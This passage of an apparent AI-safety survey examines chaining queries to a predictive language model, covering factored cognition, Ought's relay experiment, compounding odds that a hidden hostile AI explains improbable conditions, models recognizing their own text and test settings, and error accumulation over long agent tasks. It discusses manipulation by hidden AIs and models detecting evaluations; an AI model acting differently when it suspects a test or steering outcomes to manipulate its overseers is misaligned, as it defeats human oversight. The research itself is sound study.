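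These models were pure predictors, so the experiment is directly relevant to chains of predictor queries, although its world of yes-or-no variables is very simple. The results suggest splitting a task into pieces that the literature already connects. Questions about such pieces also tend to be ordinary, requiring no improbable condition. However, chained answers vary from one attempt to the next. They were worse than direct answers with one or two attempts, and better only after averaging more than three. In the earlier six-section report, asking for every section ten times would raise the total risk from 0.006% to about 0.06%.

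### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem through many small pieces of thinking, each done with little knowledge of the rest. The research non-profit Ought explained the idea in a 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. A person receives a question in an isolated workspace. They can answer it, make notes or write subquestions, which go to people in other workspaces, who can ask subquestions too. Each person combines the answers they get back and passes the result up. Ought suggested limiting each workspace to about 15 minutes. People can pass on a large object, such as a book, as a reference without reading it.

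Here is a small tree of questions, with round numbers for easy arithmetic:

- What does a city of 500,000 people pay to power its street lights for a year? *$3 million*
  - How much electricity do the lights use? *20 million kilowatt-hours*
    - How many street lights does a city of that size have? *50,000*
    - How much electricity does one street light use in a year? *400 kilowatt-hours*
  - What does a city pay per kilowatt-hour? *$0.15*

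The person answering the question about one light doesn't need to know anything about the city or its budget. The person above multiplies 50,000 by 400, and the person at the top multiplies the result by 15 cents. None of the questions involves an unusual premise.

The tree also shows how splitting can go wrong. Suppose the person counting the lights knows that this city has installed efficient lamps that each use 160 kilowatt-hours a year. The correct total is then $1.2 million. But nobody asked that person how much energy the lamps use, and the person who was asked doesn't know which city it is.

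A tree of people soon becomes too large to run. *Iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano proposed as a way to train AI systems, replaces most of it with a trained model:

1. A person answers questions with the help of two assistants, who each answer subquestions.
2. Developers train a model to give the answers that this group of three would give.
3. The person answers new questions with the help of two copies of the model.
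4. Developers train a better model to imitate the new group, and the process repeats.

The second group still has three members, but each assistant does the work of three people, so the group imitates a tree of seven people. If every imitation were perfect, ten rounds would give the same answers as a tree of 2,047 people. Ought calls enlarging the group "amplification" and the training step "distillation".

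Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could run HCH, but researchers can try to approximate it and use it to ask what unlimited decomposition could achieve. A predictor offers another way to approximate HCH, since a user can condition each query on text that makes a particular trusted person the likely author. The final answer may still be untrustworthy even if everyone consulted is trustworthy.

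Ought pointed out that a tree of workspaces can in principle run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, it is because people working in short sessions could not come up with the right algorithm. A reader of the talk asked why anyone would break up a question that one person could answer, given that the trained model learns only from the top-level question and its answer. There is little reason to do so for questions like the one about street lights, but the method is meant for questions too hard for the person at the top. In notes added later, Ought said that the training step would probably need reinforcement learning to be competitive, and a model trained that way may no longer be a pure predictor.

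### Ought's relay experiment

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that Ought ran between September and November 2018 to test whether strangers could solve programming problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. Its puzzles require both mathematical insight and a working program. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and began writing code. After ten minutes, a new player who had not seen the work took over. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

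The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Individuals might have needed about the same total time to solve all 40. However, many chains stopped early, and only 25 had more than five players.

The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress on a problem about numbers whose neighboring digits differ by one, but a single wrong line of code remained at the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only one part in a hundred million, which still did not count as correct. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading.

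The relay worked better when an earlier player had left a task that made sense on its own. For one problem, the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On another problem, the players built quickly on each other's work and found the answer in three attempts. Players began to label their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and listing what to do next.

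Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They did not run a controlled comparison, and practiced teams might have done better. The relay also had people work in sequence on one growing document, rather than answer isolated questions arranged in a tree. According to its December 2018 progress update, Ought chose this setup to see which strategies people would invent when the software did not impose a tree. In 2019 it ran experiments with trees, using separate software called Mosaic, and shifted its attention from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work.

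A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so reading time, the players' worst problem, would hardly affect it. But a predictor that reads the whole document also conditions its predictions on everything in it. The problem of the hidden bug applies more directly to a model, because a query about one part of a program may not contain enough information to reveal a mistake in another part.

### Wentworth's objection

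In 2022, in what he called an uncharitable rant, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people should know this. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Defenders of HCH say that its members, unlike real bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are also decent people trying to help, and that their organizations fail because coordination is hard and work rarely divides cleanly.

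He thought the relay had turned out exactly as expected. A participant had told him that people kept repeating each other's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. He also gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and hires a lawyer who knows the law to write it. He would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had centuries and strong financial incentives to solve this problem, but he saw no good general solution.

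Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as on production lines. But a plan to solve AI alignment by factored cognition would fail if there were even one subproblem that people could not divide. He also worried that people in a large tree would tend to pass messages up if they seemed urgent and persuasive, whether or not they were true. The answer that reaches the top may then be the most persuasive of a vast number, even if everyone involved was honest.

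Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, doubted that the comparison with human institutions holds. Economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organizations to their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one person would have far less conflict. They would also supply unlimited free labor for coordination. Wentworth answered that small start-ups whose members largely share a goal still have serious coordination problems, because it is hard to tell which part of a project caused a success or failure. In support, another commenter described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted one another completely, yet they spent hours each week negotiating rules until they began charging each other a fee for the risk of infection, so that each person could see how much their choices affected the others.

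Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, pointed out that an AI bureaucracy would use the same model in every position. Developers could therefore train it once to follow an elaborate method of working together, whereas a human organization has to train every employee. Wentworth found this persuasive, but said that anyone relying on it should first test such methods on people. Shah also noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of about 2^100 agents, which might use strategies that no human organization could. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

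Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long on one hard problem as he would take alone, and thought that on an easier problem the fifth person might ignore the first four and solve it. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Since both men had expected the relay to go badly, its result could do little to settle their disagreement.

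The objection is weaker against a chain of predictor queries than against factored cognition as a complete plan for alignment. A research group writing one report needs only that report to divide well, and it can ask for a whole section at a time instead of ten minutes' work. The contract example still applies, because a predictor asked for one section lacks any details about the others that the group forgot to include in the query.

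### Answering subquestions in isolation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early measurement of how much a language model's performance drops when it answers each part of a task in isolation. The model was an assistant trained from the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, which is far less capable than current models. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

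In the first method, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model worked through the question in one continuous text. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answers, still in one text. In the third, it wrote subquestions such as "How big is an average Great Dane?" and answered each one in a separate context, without access to the original question. It was then given the original question with all the subanswers and chose a final answer.

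The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on what it wrote. They also gave the model misleading hints, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much its accuracy changed.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by inserted mistakes | Effect of misleading hints on accuracy |
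|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with step-by-step reasoning, but made the reasoning a much better guide to the answer. The isolation also protected against misleading hints, because an isolated subquestion about Great Danes couldn't contain the hint. Subquestions answered in a shared context did worse on the misleading-hint test than step-by-step reasoning.

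Splitting helped most on questions that needed several facts. On one such set, HotpotQA, the model's accuracy was 77% when it answered immediately after seeing examples and 83% when it answered subquestions in isolation. On elementary science questions, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%, presumably because many of them couldn't be usefully split and splitting them only added chances for error.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment's final step would create a problem for a predictor. The model received every subanswer at once, which would bring back the improbable condition that separate queries avoid, so a group using a predictor might prefer to have people combine the answers.

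### Tasks that resist splitting

Some problems seem to require one mind that holds all the relevant information. Ought expected trouble with an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook, because the reader would normally have built up concepts and habits by solving dozens of easier exercises. A group of people with 15 minutes each would have to write those concepts and habits down. Ought also planned to test puzzles that people give up on in the evening and solve in the shower the next morning. It planned to test judgments about whether a politician's statement is true as well, since these may depend on rules of thumb that people find hard to put into words.

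In the discussion of Wentworth's argument, one commenter described engineering work in which teams of about ten people designed devices and had to explain things to each other constantly. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once someone realized that the customer needed something slightly different. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have missed these solutions, because no one would have known enough about both sides of the problem. For a predictor, this kind of task favors larger queries with more background, although the added background makes the condition less probable.

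Other tasks divide easily but have to be done in order. To find where the cups are after the hundredth swap, you need to know where they were after the ninety-ninth, or have a summary of the earlier swaps that takes similar work to produce. Extra assistants can't shorten such a task, because every step depends on the last. The scaffold has to pass each answer to the next query, where it becomes part of the condition, so an early mistake can make all the later answers wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that their strongest result probably requires too many steps to be practical for a large model.

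In a third kind of task, one part is as hard as the whole. For example, a group might divide an unsolved problem into "find the key idea" and "write up the solution". The second part is nearly certain to succeed once the first is done, so finding the key idea is about as improbable as producing the complete solution. Using separate queries then gains almost nothing, as with the easy and hard steps earlier.

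Ought hoped to handle such cases by first asking how to approach the problem, then asking for the result of that approach. The first question can have subquestions, so a large budget could produce a much better way to divide the problem than the person at the top would have thought of. This helps if good strategies are easier to find than solutions, but if finding the right strategy is the hard part, the difficulty just moves to the first question.

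Hubinger and colleagues point out that a split that comes naturally to people may suit a predictive model badly, while a split that suits the model hints that an AI is involved. A team of researchers would divide a report into sections and spend months on each, but one section may be more than the model can write well. The model might do better with 600 tiny questions in a fixed format, each asking for one number or one sentence. People rarely write to each other like that, but programs that use language models often do, so the model may predict the answer an AI would give. It would be safer to divide the task into parts that people already write, such as a lemma in a paper, a reply to a referee or an entry in a laboratory notebook.

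## Passing one query's answer to the next

Separate queries keep the risk of manipulation low only if no query contains another's answer. But in research, a group can't ask what follows from a discovery until it has the discovery. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the obvious solution, pasting the first answer into the second prompt, is unsafe with a predictor.

Suppose a group wants five years of research but will predict only one year at a time, so that nobody in the predicted world has long to build a hostile AI. In the first query, the group describes a team starting work and requests its report from a year later. To get the second year, the group writes a new prompt in which the team starts work with that report in hand. A year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and by the fifth query, the team begins with four years of unexplained results. The predictor's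 prior probability that a hidden AI was there from the start and faked everything stays the same, so a hidden AI eventually becomes the better explanation for the results.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the problem rules out most factored cognition with predictors, because a tree of questions depends on passing subanswers to someone who builds on them. Lucassen ran into the same problem. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests that a group that badly needs long, unbroken thought might chain simulations together, but it lists how to do this at an acceptable risk as an open question.

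### How conditions multiply

Let E1 be the condition that a good first section of the report exists, E2 the condition that a good second section exists, and so on. When queries share a context, the predictor has to assume all the conditions so far, and the chain rule of probability gives

P(E1, E2, ..., Ek) = P(E1) × P(E2 given E1) × ... × P(Ek given E1, ..., Ek−1).

The odds of manipulation at step k are r divided by this product. In the six-part report, r is one in a million and each section independently has a probability of one in ten, so the odds rise tenfold at every step.

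| Sections in the condition | Probability in a natural world | Odds, manipulated to natural | Chance that this answer is manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The sixth query is as improbable as a single request for the whole report, and the group has already risked a manipulated answer on each of the first five. If the model draws a new predicted world for each query, the chance that at least one answer is manipulated is about 55%, compared with 50% for the single request and 0.006% for six queries that don't pass answers on.

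The result is much better when the sections tend to occur together. If each later section has a 90% chance of existing once the earlier ones do, all six appear in about 6% of natural worlds, and the odds at the last step are only about 1 to 59,000. But a section that depends on an earlier one doesn't necessarily become likely once the earlier one exists. For example, a proof that needs a certain lemma may still be very hard to find for someone who has the lemma.

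### Sampling, selecting and moving text

The odds in the table rise because each query demands another good section. The mere presence of the predictor's own text in the context does not raise them, at least on average. Let M be the event that the predicted world is manipulated, and let T be a passage that the predictor has just written. If the user lets the predictor carry on from there, the average probability of manipulation after the passage is

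sum over passages t of P(t) × P(M given t) = sum over t of P(M and t) = P(M).

This is the law of total expectation. Some passages raise the estimated probability of manipulation and others lower it, but these changes cancel on average if passages appear with the probabilities the predictor assigns them.

For example, suppose a manipulator writes the report in 100 of 100,000 possible worlds. Its reports always open brilliantly, while only one in a hundred natural reports does.

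| Opening of the report | Natural worlds | Manipulated worlds | Chance of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 999 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Ordinary | 98,901 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |

A user who accepts whatever opening the predictor writes and lets it finish the report has a 0.1% chance of getting a manipulator's work, the same as before the predictor wrote anything. Splitting the writing into several calls doesn't change this chance, because the whole text comes from one predicted world.

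Suppose instead that the user draws 100 openings and continues from a brilliant one if there is one. The chance of finding one is 67%, and 9.1% of brilliant openings come from a manipulator, so the risk rises to about 6%. The user has changed which openings the predictor continues, even though no prompt has asked for brilliance and the predictor's estimate for each opening is the same as before. A scaffold does the same when it tests each answer and passes on only those that succeed.

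The calculation also requires the user to sample at the predictor's own probabilities. Many programs instead lower the "temperature", which makes the most likely words even more likely to be chosen. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested the effect on the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had only pre-training. The model's uncertainty about the next word stayed roughly level as it wrote at the normal temperature, but fell steadily at lower temperatures as unsurprising words accumulated. The experiment did not measure beliefs about manipulation, but it shows that the sampling method can change a predictor's later estimates.

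Moving text to a different setting raises the risk even if nobody has selected it. Suppose a team has a one-in-ten chance of producing a given report over a year, but only one in 10,000 of having it on the first day. If a manipulator could arrange either, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 100,000 when the report comes at the end of the year and 1 to 100 when the team pastes it in at the start. Gathering subanswers from separate queries into a single prompt also moves them to a new setting. Each subanswer may be ordinary in its own predicted world, but few natural worlds might contain them all.

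### What else the predictor may infer

Surprising text can have explanations other than a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability can't compound forever, because the predictor will at some point correctly infer that a predictive model like itself produced the research. They still consider this dangerous, because the most likely such model, by the predictor's estimate, may not be aligned.

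The predictor may also treat the text as a prompt for a language model. Its training data probably contains examples of such prompts, and a prompt could be the best explanation for a strange enough text. The predictor might then continue the prompt as a person would, such as by adding further instructions, instead of writing the next section.

Another possibility is that the model treats the text it is predicting as its own output. Ordinary forecasts can already have several consistent answers when people act on them. Let f(p) be the probability that an event happens if the model announces probability p. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a *fixed point* of f. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model whose prediction of a stock market fall causes the fall by leading people to sell. A forecast of no fall might have been just as accurate. When the model predicts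 its own next sentence, f(p) equals p for every p, so accuracy no longer determines what it writes. If it assigns a 90% chance to writing "yes" and then writes "yes" 90% of the time, its forecast is accurate, and a forecast of 10% would have been equally accurate.

Something else then has to determine the answer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might favor answers that make the world easy to predict, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. In a chain, a more agentic model could also choose its early answers to make its later predictions easier. Even a model that optimizes only its current prediction might do this if it is uncertain which query in the chain it is answering.

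One remedy is to keep the model from detecting where the text came from. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this can work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. A genuine document from the future might include the prime factors of a number too large to factor today, which a forger could not supply. They are more hopeful about training a model to treat any input as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it, and to predict what would follow. They are unsure whether training would produce this habit, but they expect developers to work on it because a model that predicts only itself has little commercial value.

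*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) offers a loose analogy. The researchers had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages moved towards a characteristic region of style and behavior, even after the researchers removed the effect of the topic. Each model's final messages were closer to one another than to those of the nearest other model. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did runs in which neither copy had a side to defend. Feeding a model's output back to it can thus produce style and behavior that depend heavily on the model's habits. However, these were trained assistants having conversations, and the experiment did not require them to predict their own effects.

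### Imitative amplification with a predictor

*Imitative amplification* is the form of iterated amplification in which each new model learns to imitate a person aided by copies of the previous one. If the model is a predictor, both problems above arise. The training data comes partly from an AI, so an AI is more likely to be the author of the text the model predicts. The model may also infer that its own outputs help produce the answers it has to predict.

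Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about this combination but describe how it might work. Suppose an early model guesses what the training process will eventually produce and gives that answer immediately. The developers were going to get that result anyway, so predicting it should be no worse than carrying out the process, and it might save time. Whether the predictor is safe then depends on whether amplification is safe.

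This argument fails if the model predicts anything else, such as a hostile superintelligence pretending to take part in amplification. One such model could corrupt the whole process, because every other model predicting the final result would have to account for the superintelligence's influence.

The argument can also fail without any hostile AI, because early guesses can change the final result. In principle, amplification has a single fixed point if every subquestion is strictly simpler than the question above it. The street-light calculation meets this condition because the number of lights and the power each uses don't depend on the total, so only one total is consistent with them. But someone might break "Is this design safe?" into subquestions that include "Would a careful reviewer approve it?", and the person who gets that question might ask whether the design is safe. The answers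 are then consistent whether both are "yes" or both are "no". If an early model guesses "yes", later models can learn "yes" from it.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people could always avoid such loops, and any real process stops at a finite depth. The outcome might then depend on which of the consistent answers the early models gave. If they gave whichever answer made the world most predictable, the result could be very unsafe.

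### Whether models recognize their own text

Whether a chain runs into these problems depends partly on whether models detect where their inputs come from. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that several language models could identify summaries they had written (cited in *From Implicit to Explicit*, 2025). Later results were mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they rated best, regardless of who had written it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on one another's texts and also reported a negative result on self-recognition.

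All these tests asked models to identify their own work. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a reaction that occurs without asking the model anything. They had five trained assistants answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each assistant all five sets of answers and measured how uncertain it was about every next word. Every assistant was most confident when reading its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

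The base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3 showed almost no such effect. OLMo-3's developers published copies of the model from several stages of training. In those copies, the effect appeared after training on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on people's preferences extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it further. *From Implicit to Explicit* describes a similar contrast in Llama-3-8B, whose assistant version could recognize its own writing while its base version did poorly.

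This is fairly good news for chains of pure predictor queries, but the models are well behind the strongest ones of 2026, and confidence about the next word isn't the same as a belief about the author. A predictor could also detect that a year of research has appeared overnight without recognizing its own style.

Trained models may notice when someone else has written even a few words of their answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and discuss it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". They had instructed the model to report afterwards whether someone else had started its answer. On five such questions, it put the probability of this between 56% and 99%. The researchers then altered its internal record of the question, as if the user had asked about haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four cases and to 16% in the fifth. The model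 was apparently comparing the answer with what it had intended to say. A scaffold that pastes an earlier result into the assistant's turn, as though the model had just written it, could cause the same kind of mismatch.

### Whether models recognize artificial settings

A query built by a scaffold may look unlike anything a person would write. The closest evidence on whether models notice comes from research on how well they can tell a test from real use. The usual measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in that study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents.

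Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts and chose the most revealing questions for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. The models were asked to judge each transcript, so these results are closer to an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured how the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. They then used this difference to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test, scoring above 0.7 in every model. In Olmo models, the distinction already existed after pre-training and became clearer after training on example conversations. So even a pure predictor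 may internally represent whether a prompt is artificial, although the honesty questions also differed from the real conversations in subject and style.

The models' answers rarely showed any of this. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and the figure was above 99% for the base versions of Olmo. A group therefore can't assume that a predictor has accepted a condition as genuine just because its answer contains no objection.

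More realistic formatting has limited benefit. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested. Similarly, a finished solution to an unsolved problem would be surprising in any format.

### Drift over long conversations

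A long shared context can also change the character that a model portrays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction in their internal activity that separates the usual assistant from the other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

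The content of the latest message mattered more than how far the model had already drifted. It explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Even a long series of requests for technical sections should therefore cause little drift. But if the scaffold pastes an answer with an odd voice into the latest message, that answer could affect the next reply.

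These models had a trained character to drift from, but a pure predictor has none. Lu and colleagues found the same direction in base models, where it favors helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. In a predictor, a change of character would mean that the text so far had changed its estimate of who was writing.

### Four ways to use earlier results

Hubinger and colleagues favor running queries in parallel and never passing one query's answer to another. In the six-part report, this keeps the odds of manipulation at 1 to 100,000 for every query, but one section can build on another only if people do that work. They also suggest asking the predictor for promising ways to split the problem, which people are more likely to have written than a solution.

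If later sections need earlier results, a short summary may be enough. An accurate summary is at least as probable as the full section, because it fits every world that contains the section and perhaps others. Suppose each section appears in one natural world in ten, but the one fact that later sections need from it holds in half of them. The last query then has to assume five such facts and one good section, which together have a probability of 1 in 320. The odds of manipulation are about 1 to 3,000, instead of even. This follows Lucassen's advice to impose the broadest condition that works.

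Shortening a text doesn't help if its surprising part remains. A one-line counterexample to a famous conjecture would be about as hard to explain as a 50-page paper. A summary also omits the reasoning, so whoever writes the next section can't check or adapt it.

A person could instead restate the result in their own words. This removes the model's style and any traces of the scaffold, and it makes a human author more likely because a human did write the text. However, restating is slow, and the person can pass on only what they understand. The content also remains as improbable as before.

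The group could go further by confirming the result, publishing it, and waiting for a predictor trained on data that includes it, so that the next query would not have to assume it. Each step could take months or years. A string of surprising publications might also make later predictors more likely to infer that something is amiss. Hubinger and colleagues raise this concern about acting on predictions in unusual ways.

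The remaining option is to present the result as a supposition: "Suppose the following lemma is true. What follows from it?" The predictor then has to assume only that someone has written a supposition, which people often do. The lemma doesn't have to be true, or known to anyone, in the predicted world. This works best in mathematics, where an author can draw conclusions from a statement without believing it. A long and detailed supposition would still be suspicious, because someone would have had to come up with the details.

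In exchange, the predicted author knows less. A researcher who merely supposes that a new method works has to guess things that someone who had made it work would know, such as why it works and what nearly went wrong, and may suspect that it doesn't work. The predictor might also treat the text as fiction. Lucassen wondered whether developers could train a predictor to accept statements from an "omniscient narrator", which would let users stipulate facts about the predicted world without supplying documents as evidence. He left open whether such training is possible. It is also unclear whether restricting the predictor's hypotheses in this way would carry the same risk as an ordinary condition.

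## Keeping errors from accumulating over many steps

Mistakes in one query's result carry over to the later queries that use it. Even if every predicted world is natural, the authors in those worlds sometimes drop minus signs and misread instructions.

### The geometric law

Suppose a result is right only if every step is right, each step goes wrong with probability e, and errors at different steps are independent. A chain of m steps then succeeds with probability

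(1 − e)^m.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that answers 99% of questions correctly has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. To have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, a model can make no more than about one error per 10,000 steps on average.

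Accumulating errors give a group another reason not to split a task too finely. If each section of the six-part report has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the whole report will be free of mistakes 94% of the time. If the group instead asks 600 tiny questions with the same error rate, the report will be free of mistakes only 0.2% of the time. To match the six-section approach, the model would have to get each tiny question wrong only about once in 10,000 tries.

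*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model can complete ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps with a given chance of success s, where e is the error rate per step. For a 50% chance, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement that would barely show on a test of short questions therefore makes the feasible chain ten times longer.

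The law assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later in the chain corrects them. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Most evidence on how success falls with length comes from AI agents, trained models that use tools and act over many steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. In early 2025, the best agent had a time horizon of 59 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

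Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for METR's early results, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The time horizon is then a half-life. An agent succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks of that length, a quarter at twice the length and an eighth at three times the length. This is the geometric law with very small steps. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which an agent has to get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

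He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The hazard rate is an agent's chance of failing in the next minute, given that it hasn't failed yet. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had added a parameter, k, that lets this rate change during a task. It equals 1 if the rate is constant and is less than 1 if the rate falls. Hamilton estimated k to be about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

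The difference matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. The table applies both formulas to a time horizon of 27 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

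The lower rows are extrapolations, because METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates. It found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a result that falls between the two columns. Ord adds that a third formula fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

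The falling hazard may also come from averaging over different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 10%. The average success rate is 63% over 10 steps and 47% over 20. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 39%. The hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task, because most attempts that survive the first 10 steps are at easy tasks. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data are compatible even with a hazard that rises during every task.

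Zhao addresses this by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If each task has its own constant hazard, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the two shorter attempts both succeed more often than the longer one. They did so for five leading models in an older version of METR's data, which suggests a rising hazard. In a newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. How the hazard changes during a task therefore remains uncertain, and a group planning a chain would do better to measure the error rate on its own steps than to infer it from a time horizon.

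### How errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested one mechanism that would make the hazard rise. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

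The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured how often it updated the total correctly at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so the length of the conversation was not their main problem. But they too made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

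A predictor should be expected to behave this way, because a column of sums with several mistakes probably came from a careless author, whose next sum is more likely to be wrong. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model less likely to produce the most probable continuation of the text. Alternatively, the models may have reasoned about each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. If the first explanation is correct, pure predictors are more prone to this problem than the reasoning models people now use.

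Two 2026 studies report that agents' success falls faster than the geometric law predicts, but their evidence is mixed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models, all much weaker than the best models of 2026. In one task, the agent followed a hidden trail by inspecting each point to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step trails. From that rate, the law predicts 76% for 16-step trails, but the model completed only 13%. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs.

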